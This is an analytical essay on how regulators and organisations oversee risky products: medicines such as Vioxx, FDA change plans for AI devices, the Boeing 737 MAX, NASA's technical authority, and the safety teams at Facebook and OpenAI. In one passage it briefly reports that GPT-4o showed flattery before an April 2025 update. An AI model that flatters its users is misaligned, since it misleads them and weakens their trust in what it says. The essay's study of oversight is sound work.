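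Parliament passed a version of the toughest element, the reversed burden of proof, in 2013, but the government dropped it before it took effect. Regulators therefore still have to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. The Commission had warned in 2013 that reforms made while memories were fresh would be at risk once the economy improved.

Cases can also take years and end in small penalties. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a supplier was ready. Still, a chief information officer elsewhere who reads about the case will probably ask suppliers more questions before approving a release.

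Personal accountability conflicts with the blameless reviews that software teams use, and it may also make managers as cautious as Zuckerberg feared. British regulators reduce the conflict by asking whether a senior manager took reasonable steps, so an engineer's honest mistake need not end anyone's career. Some conflict probably remains, because the engineer's account of the mistake may become evidence against the manager.

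### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, usually with limits on the duration and the number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016. The firm can test the product before paying the full cost of complying with regulation, and the regulator sees it at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, while it is still easy to change.

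*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) measured how the British sandbox affected participating firms. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not entered, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The paper attributed this partly to investors learning more about the firms, and partly to lower regulatory costs and less uncertainty about the rules.

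These results measure investment, so they don't show that the products were safer. Investors might pay more for a firm because a regulator has examined it or because it now has a clearer route to the market, and neither reason depends on how many customers the product harms. The regulator also chose which firms to admit, so the sandbox may have attracted and selected firms that would have raised more money anyway. To learn about safety, researchers would have to follow the products after the test and compare complaints and losses with those from similar products that never entered the sandbox.

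A test that finds no harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a firm tries a payment app on 1,000 customers and none of them loses money, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of users who would. That could still mean 3,000 people losing money once the app has a million users. And if borrowers only begin to default on a loan in its second year, a six-month test will end too early to show it.

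## How are medicines and aircraft governed once in use?

Drug trials can also easily miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. According to MDedge, most of the trials used to decide whether a drug reaches the American market enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Regulators of medicines and aircraft therefore keep monitoring products after approving them.

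### How often approved drugs turn out to have new risks

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

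Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. When the FDA learns of a new danger, it usually leaves the drug on sale and warns doctors, so that they can stop prescribing it to the patients most at risk. This works because a doctor decides who gets the drug, but chatbot users have no one in that role.

Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as other drugs. But drugs that it approved just before its deadline for a decision had 1.9 times as many as others, and drugs that went through its accelerated pathway had 2.2 times as many. Reviewers can presumably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and they may have wanted more time for the decisions they made just before the deadline.

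A later study of cancer drugs, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, reports that 36 of 52 such drugs had a safety action after approval, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Under their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs would qualify.

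### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's painkiller for arthritis, on 20 May 1999. It did less damage to the stomach than older painkillers. Two trials that Merck had designed mainly for other purposes revealed its danger to the heart.

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 with a history of bowel polyps |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
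| Compared with | Naproxen, an older painkiller | Placebo |
| Harm measured | Heart attacks | Blood clots, mainly affecting the heart and brain |
| Rate on Vioxx | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Rate in the comparison group | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The FDA had the data from the VIGOR trial by June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. There were about 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and four among those taking naproxen. Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and without a placebo group the trial could not show which. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the trial's investigators suggested naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. Nobody had shown that naproxen prevented heart attacks, and it would have had to prevent four out of five to explain the whole difference.

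Scientists urged the FDA to ask for more safety trials, but according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the agency asked Merck only to add precautions to the label. The warning appeared in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the data.

Merck's APPROVe trial settled the matter by accident. It was testing whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps, which meant giving some patients a placebo for three years. NEJM Clinician reported that the extra cardiovascular risk became apparent only in the last 18 months, so a six-month trial would have missed it. About 46 patients on Vioxx had cardiovascular events, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

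Estimates of the harm vary widely. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, which researchers calculated from the records of a large Californian health provider. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a much larger figure of 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, which comes from multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. This figure is probably much too high, because the APPROVe patients took Vioxx for up to three years and many ordinary users must have taken it for only a few weeks.

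The usual warning system detected little of this. Regulators rely mainly on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, who may fail to report more than 90% of serious reactions. Heart attacks are especially easy to miss because they are common among older people. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has one has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. In the World Health Organization's database, the number of reports linking Vioxx to heart attacks did not pass the statistical threshold for a warning until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

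Hospital records might have given a better warning about Vioxx. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals rose above their normal range in January 2000, eight months after the drug went on sale, and that the excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. The study covers only those two hospitals, and its researchers knew which drug to look for. Someone looking at the same numbers in 2000 would have seen a rise with many possible causes, but it might still have justified a proper trial.

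### The office that approved and the office that watched

David Graham, who led the research behind the American estimate, worked in the FDA's drug safety office. In November 2004 he told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions.

Two years later the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, examined how the FDA divided this work. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, found a serious imbalance between the office that reviewed new drugs and the office that monitored them once they were on sale. The reviewing office had the final say on what to do about a drug already on the market, and the monitoring office could only advise it. The people who had approved a drug therefore also decided whether approving it had been a mistake. The Institute recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions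 after approval.

Another problem was that the FDA could start proceedings to withdraw a drug, but had to negotiate with the manufacturer for anything less drastic, such as a new warning. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to order a company to study a suspected risk after approval, order a change to the label, restrict how a risky drug reached patients, and fine companies that disobeyed. Congress also told it to build a system for searching health records, with a target of 100 million patients by 2012, so that it would depend less on doctors choosing to report problems.

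The FDA has often used its power to order studies. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 new drugs the agency approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required study. Not all of these studies were required under the 2007 law, which is one of four legal grounds for requiring them, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains. A required study protects nobody until the company finishes it.

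### Agreeing on software changes in advance

A pill stays the same after approval, but the maker of an AI medical device may want to retrain it every few months. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that, under American rules, regulators assess a device at one moment and expect it to stay largely unchanged. If a maker had to seek permission for every significant change, it might leave an outdated model in use to avoid applying.

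The FDA handles later changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan, which it describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and a version reissued in August 2025. The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects, explains how the maker will handle retraining, testing and release for each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again. If a change is not in the plan or fails its tests, the maker needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

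One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it catches stays within a set margin of the original.

The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points, which sets the threshold at 87%. The maker tests a retrained version on 1,000 emergencies, and it catches 89%. The one-sided 95% lower bound on its true rate is about 87.4%, so it passes. If the maker had tested it on only 200 emergencies and it had still caught 89%, the lower bound would have been about 85.4%, and it would have failed. The maker therefore has to run a test large enough to show that the new version is not much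 worse.

Each new version is always compared with the original device. If the maker could compare each version with the one before, five updates could each lose three percentage points and still pass, leaving an alarm that caught only 75% of emergencies. Comparing with the original is a simple defence against the normalisation of deviance.

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained alarm can predict instability before it begins. That would be very useful to a nurse, but the maker cannot claim it under the plan and has to make a new submission, because the plan contains no agreed way to test predictions. In the guidance, the FDA also asks makers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, though its recommendations are not legally binding.

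A real case from July 2026 is Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, used a plan to add the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the information the software considers. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The new version detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and was slightly better at recognising patients who did not have the disease. When a patient's lung capacity is missing, the software uses the old version.

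These improvements were small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the same minimum standards as the original, detecting more than 30% of cases and correctly ruling out the disease in more than 80% of patients without it. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old version on either measure, and it met all of these requirements. Ten points is a generous margin for software that detects 41% of cases, because it equals about a quarter of the cases detected. How much protection a plan gives depends on figures like this one, which the maker proposes and the FDA accepts.

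Few makers have used the scheme so far. Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not say why. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies as a problem for the more innovative devices.

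Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. By April 2026, 34 radiology AI devices had them, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the public summaries of these plans did not mention continuous monitoring or specify what fall in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain more, but from the public record, the scheme seems much better at controlling changes the maker wants to make than at detecting when a device's performance declines by itself.

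### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees carry out checks on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA would otherwise need many more engineers. But they work for the company whose schedule they may have to delay. Within the FAA itself, managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to a congressional finding described in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

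The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s aircraft, in March 2017. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which staff of the Democratic majority wrote after an 18-month investigation. It describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond in four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or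 the airlines.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches would cut power to the tail control. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died.

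Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to handle this kind of failure. In December its engineers estimated what would happen if pilots had the reminder but Boeing never fixed the software. They assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, and predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life, or about one crash every two years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which was expected by July 2019.

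The FAA was considering a wait of about seven months, so the risk in that period was much smaller than the figure of 15 crashes suggests. That figure covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft had about a 2% chance of another crash before July. The chance was perhaps 5%, because the fleet would take years to reach 4,800 and the 15 crashes would therefore occur over fewer total years of flying. Officials might have thought this tolerable, given the cost of grounding every MAX in the world.

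The estimate fitted the record badly. Before the first crash, at most about 240 aircraft had been flying for 17 months, or no more than 340 aircraft-years. Anyone who accepted a rate as low as the FAA's had to believe either that the first crash was very bad luck or that a reminder would make the aircraft at least ten times safer. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to the committee's staff by saying that pilots were part of the system. The committee never learned which senior officials had seen the estimate.

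Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft in the meantime. In November a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and other regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

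Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed, which seems right, because one broken sensor could bring down an aircraft that met them.

### Reporting, investigation and compulsory repairs

Airliners are nevertheless very safe, partly because the industry is unusually good at learning from its failures. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

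The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses, and staff remove names from the reports before sharing the lessons. The FAA pays for the system but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

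After an aircraft accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the cause. It does not certify aircraft or punish anyone, and since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. It can therefore say that the FAA made a mistake without having to defend a decision of its own. The FDA's reviewing office was not in that position with Vioxx, because it had made the original decision on the drug. The Board can only recommend changes, and the FAA may refuse them.

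If the FAA decides that an aircraft needs a repair, it issues an airworthiness directive, and no operator can legally fly the aircraft without complying, even one that would rather wait. But the order after the Lion Air crash was also a directive, and it made an inadequate remedy compulsory by requiring airlines to put the reminder in their manuals.

### What would work for AI

Protected reporting probably transfers best to AI. It needs no licensing system or agreed way of counting harm, since one good account of a near miss can warn everyone else. AI companies could start by paying an outside body to collect reports from their staff and customers, as the FAA pays NASA to do in aviation. They would have to agree not to punish people for honest reports, and they might worry that lawyers would demand the reports in court.

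Independent investigation should also work for AI, if investigators can get the evidence. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and investigators can examine the wreckage after a crash. An AI developer may have changed the model before an investigation begins, so it would need to keep a copy of each version and enough logs to reconstruct the event. Because the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to share these records voluntarily, an outside body would also need some legal power to obtain them.

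Change control plans transfer in part to AI models. A developer could use a model's behaviour at release as a fixed baseline and measure every update against it. With GPT-4o, this might have exposed the flattery already present before the April 2025 update. Listing changes in advance is harder, because new abilities are often the reason for updating a general-purpose model. An intensive-care alarm performs one function, so unexpected abilities are rare enough to justify a new submission for each.

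Medicine's timetable is too slow for AI. GPT-4o left ChatGPT 21 months after its release. Among the drugs in Downing's study that had a safety event, the median time to the first one was more than twice as long. By the time a three-year trial like APPROVe finished, most people would have stopped using the model it tested. The trial could still be worth running if later models shared the behaviour it studied, but the developer could argue that they did not.

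Oversight of both medicines and aircraft also depends on being able to count harms. Everyone agrees on what a crash is, and airlines know how many flights they operate. The harm from Vioxx was harder to identify because heart attacks are common and have other causes, but a heart attack is still a definite event in a hospital record. Many AI harms are less definite. This is already a problem for medical AI. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot register a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

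Change control plans, required studies and grounding orders all depend on an authority that can refuse permission. Makers of medical devices accept change control plans because they would otherwise need a new submission for each change. A developer that can update its chatbot without asking anyone has no such reason to accept one. People who want AI labs to be run like airports are therefore asking for a regulator as well as better habits. That regulator would face the FAA's difficulty with delegation, probably in a worse form, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

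## Should finding capabilities and setting limits be separate jobs?

Even a strong regulator would depend on checks inside AI companies. A company can have the teams that develop a model also set its limits, or it can give that job to a separate unit. The Vioxx case favours a separate unit, because the FDA office that had approved the drug was also judging that approval. But a separate unit may learn too little about the model, learn it too late, and lack support from senior leaders.

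### Why the search for dangers loses out

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploitation, which means getting better at what an organisation already does, from exploration, which means looking for something new. Every organisation needs both, but the two compete for the same money and people. Exploration tends to lose because its returns are less certain, take longer to arrive and often benefit somebody else. Each success at exploitation also makes the organisation better at the familiar activity and less willing to try another. March concluded that learning from experience can make an organisation effective in the short run but destroy it in the long run.

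Once an AI company has a reliable recipe for training and selling models, developing a new one is closer to exploitation than exploration. Looking for unknown dangers has the disadvantages of exploration. The search may find nothing or pay off only years later, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. If March is right, a safety team that competes with product teams for a budget will gradually lose staff and computing power, even if nobody intends this. Routine checks for known dangers should fare better, because staff can finish and count them.

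March also built a simulation that bears on where to put such a team. It contains 30 facts about the world, 50 employees with random beliefs about them, and an official view that starts neutral on all of them. In each period, employees may adopt the official view where it differs from their own, and the official view may move towards the beliefs of employees who are right more often than it is. Suppose that, among these better-informed employees, those who disagree with the official view on a fact outnumber those who agree by k. The official view on that fact then changes in that period with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p measures how readily the organisation learns. If p is 0.1, a margin of one gives a 10% chance of change, and a margin of ten gives a 65% chance.

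Everyone eventually held the same beliefs, right or wrong. The organisation ended up knowing the most when it learned quickly from its employees but they adopted its view slowly. It could learn only from people who disagreed with it, so when employees conformed quickly, it ran out of people to learn from.

A safety researcher who soon thinks like the product team has little left to teach it, and a separate safety team can't teach it anything if nobody reads the warnings. A company needs safety staff who are slow to absorb its outlook but can change that outlook quickly. This is harder in practice than in the simulation, where the official view follows only people who are better informed, because a company seldom knows which of its dissenters are right.

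### Separate units joined at the top

Thirteen years later, in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman proposed that a company protect exploration by giving a new venture its own staff, methods and culture, while having the venture's head work closely with the senior managers of the existing business. They compared this design with three others in 35 attempts to launch breakthrough products or services, made by 15 business units in nine industries.

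| How the company organised the attempt | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside its existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| A team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
| An independent unit outside the management hierarchy | 4 | None |
| A separate unit joined at the top | 15 | More than 90% |

Eight of the attempts began with another design and switched to this one, and seven of them then did much better. The results are striking, but the sample is small and the companies chose their own designs. Senior managers who build links with a new unit probably also care more about whether it succeeds.

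USA Today's website struggled as an isolated unit. The newspaper set it up in 1995 as a separate operation on a different floor, with staff from outside the paper. The newspaper's executives saw the website as a competitor and had little reason to help, so it ran short of cash and began to lose staff. The head of the website wanted to separate it completely, but the publisher, Tom Curley, brought its leadership closer to the newspaper's instead. The two newsrooms stayed separate, but their leaders met every day. Curley dismissed 40% of the executive team and tied the remaining executives' bonuses to growth across the whole business.

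This suggests that a safety team should have its own staff and methods, and a leader who sits with the executives who decide on releases. But Curley's other remedies would be dangerous if applied to a safety team. A shared bonus gave the newspaper and website staff a reason to cooperate because both wanted a larger audience. A safety team sometimes has to cost the company money, and a bonus tied to growth would penalise its members for recommending delays. Dismissing executives who resist a strategy may unite a company, but a safety team is useful partly because it can resist the company's plans.

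### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a company keeps its safety team separate and gives it a new model two weeks before the announced release date. The team doesn't know which shortcuts the developers took in training or which odd results they dismissed. If the team finds a serious fault, fixing it will mean missing that date. The developers can also say, perhaps correctly, that the safety team has misunderstood the model.

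If the safety researchers had worked with the developers from the beginning, they could have raised the problem months earlier, when it was easier to fix. But they would also have helped make the decisions they were supposed to check, and their manager's bonus might depend on the release. Even if nobody bribes or threatens them, they may come to see the risks as the developers do after a year of working to the same deadlines.

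The American navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, has a partial solution. Its headquarters sets the rules for operating reactors, but key headquarters staff regularly take jobs in the field, where they learn how the ships work in practice without answering permanently to the people who run them.

### NASA's technical authority

Investigators recommended Naval Reactors to NASA as one model after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

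Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, and the programme's managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model, although the foam that had hit the shuttle was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. They briefed other engineers for 40 minutes, but the mission's managers spent three minutes on the subject.

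NASA safety staff attended these meetings but were largely silent. The shuttle programme paid for them, and they could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. They could either approve the programme engineers' work or argue with people who nearly always knew more. They had neither the independence of a separate team nor the knowledge of an embedded one.

NASA had received much the same warning in 1986, when the Challenger inquiry recommended a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA created an office at its headquarters but did not give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but it had not changed by 2003.

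The programme could also waive its own rules. NASA's records listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. NASA had not reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering standards and have the sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

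The board supported its case with examples of organisations that had good records. Naval Reactors had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about one in 1,800 reactor-years. Launches that the Aerospace Corporation independently checked for the US Air Force failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rocket comparison is weaker evidence, because the Air Force and commercial customers may have differed in more than who checked their launches. The board had also picked organisations that succeeded, and could not say how many others with a similar structure had failed.

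NASA did create the authority, and its chief engineer gave named experts "warrants" over particular systems, such as the shuttle's orbiter, or over whole technical disciplines. These experts did not report to programme managers, and their funding came from a headquarters pool. Their authority equalled the programme manager's on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disputes.

This arrangement lasted about a year. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. In 2006 he complained that some staff outside the programmes thought they owned every requirement, including those for a mission's performance. Programme managers still could not change safety requirements, and the two chains of command joined only at the administrator's office. But many of the people with this authority now also did technical work for the programmes.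 NASA gained expertise and clearer responsibilities but lost some of the independence that the Columbia board had wanted.

NASA's technical authority outlasted the shuttle, but it is still not secure. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health, which cover all space flight programmes. In February 2026 NASA reported that its safety advisory panel had named technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges. The panel wanted it to remain strong and independent as NASA relies more on commercial providers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

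Earlier that month, NASA had released a report on the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose two astronauts had to return on a different spacecraft. The investigators blamed hardware failures and "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. NASA then replaced the heads of its space operations directorate and its commercial crew programme, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. The agency had already had technical authorities for well over a decade, so having them is evidently not enough to prevent bad decisions.

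### Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook had growth teams that tried to increase use of the site and integrity teams that studied how to reduce the harm it did. In May 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that, in a 2016 internal presentation, Facebook researchers had attributed 64% of the times people joined extremist groups to the site's own recommendations. A 2018 presentation warned that Facebook's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. Staff proposed remedies, some of which would have reduced use of the site, but senior executives weakened or blocked many of them. Facebook replied that the newspaper had ignored important work the company had gone ahead with.

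In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, said the company had merged it into a larger central team so that its work on elections could be used more widely. Frances Haugen, who had worked on the team, saw this as a sign that Facebook no longer prioritised the problem, and later gave thousands of internal documents to the authorities and the press. Both may have been right, because a merger can spread a team's methods through a company while removing the manager whose main job was to object.

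In October 2023, more than 40 American states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that it had designed its products to keep children hooked and misled the public about the danger. The states drew on the company's own studies of its users. Meta said that it had already introduced dozens of tools to support teenagers and their families. If a company's research can be used against it in court, its lawyers may prefer that it does less research, or that fewer employees see the results. Separating the integrity team from the growth team does not remove this incentive. Some protection for honest internal reports, like the protection pilots have, might help, but could also make it harder for injured people to prove what a company knew.

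### Ethics staff in technology companies

Unusually, much of Facebook's internal argument became public. To find out whether other companies have similar arguments, researchers mostly have to interview staff. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published a study of the people responsible for ethics at technology companies, whom they called "ethics owners". These people had to fit their work to their companies' existing beliefs, including that talented engineers could work out the right answer themselves, that technical problems had technical solutions, and that the market set the bounds of what a company could do. This made ethics easier to accept but harder to use as a reason to stop a profitable product.

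In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues described three obstacles, based on interviews with technology workers who were trying to bring AI ethics into product development. Companies organised their work around launches, so ethical questions looked like delays. They rewarded staff for improving metrics, and ethics was hard to measure. They reorganised often, which broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to learn what product teams were doing. People who raised concerns therefore took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

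The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), include a similar case. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their team and had to compromise on methods they thought important. They had the knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide, but could not make others act on it.

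Interviews like these can show how warnings fail, but not how often. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and a product manager might remember the same events as a sensible compromise. Still, the obstacles in Ali's study closely match March's argument, since a prevented harm lacks the date and measurable result that a launch has.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. On paper the team was close to O'Reilly and Tushman's design, a separate unit with a leader near the top of the company. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Salib (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that this was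 a substantial promise, because computing power is the company's main expense.

However, the promise was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold to fivefold each year. If OpenAI's total supply quadrupled every year, the promised amount would equal 5% of it after one year and little more than 1% after two.

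The team apparently did not receive even that 20%. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its share never came close and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike had resigned earlier that month, just after Sutskever, and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that OpenAI was dissolving the team after only ten months and folding it into the company's wider research.

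OpenAI said this would integrate safety work more deeply into its research, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Salib argued instead that either OpenAI had abandoned safety for profit or it had never been serious about the danger. If safety work had merely become unnecessary, Sutskever and Leike could have moved to other well-paid research at the company instead of leaving.

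Leike's explanation supports Salib, but Sutskever's does not, since he wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. It is also possible that OpenAI's leaders meant the promise when they made it, but that product teams could show what they would gain from each additional batch of chips and the safety team could not. The safety team would then have kept losing out over ten months of such decisions, without anyone deciding to abandon it. This would still be a broken promise, and a company that expected the problem could have prevented it by reserving the chips in advance.

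OpenAI has continued to reorganise. In September 2024 it gave a board committee, which did not include Altman, the power to delay a release over safety concerns. The next month it broke up its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage, its head, left. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which was less than a year and a half old. The company described that change as routine. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, and embedding safety staff has advantages, but frequent reorganisation has the drawback that Ali and colleagues described. It also makes safety work harder for outsiders to check, because they can ask whether a named team received its computing power but not whether safety work in general did.

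### Internal audit for AI companies

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests adapting the three lines model from corporate governance to AI companies. The model has a mixed record in banks. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) concentrates on the third line, internal audit. The auditors would report to the board, as they do in banks, and could also be a point of contact for whistleblowers.

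Suppose a safety team tests a model and reports no serious danger. An auditor would ask whether the team had enough time, whether its tests could have detected the danger, and what happened to any worrying results. The auditor can notice that nobody replied to a warning without knowing the model better than its developers do, which avoids some of the information problem that separate safety teams have.

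Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that their benefit depends on whether they can recognise bad practice. Researchers studying other industries have linked internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett knew of no research on the benefits at companies developing the most advanced AI, so the case for internal audit there rests mostly on analogy. Schuett defends it as an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

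Gomez and colleagues take up the practical design. They divide what auditors could examine into three levels and judge the costs of each.

| What auditors examine | Example | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour | Quickly | High | High |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring and access controls work | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
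| The company's decisions | Whether concerns reach people who can act on them | Slowly | Low | Low |

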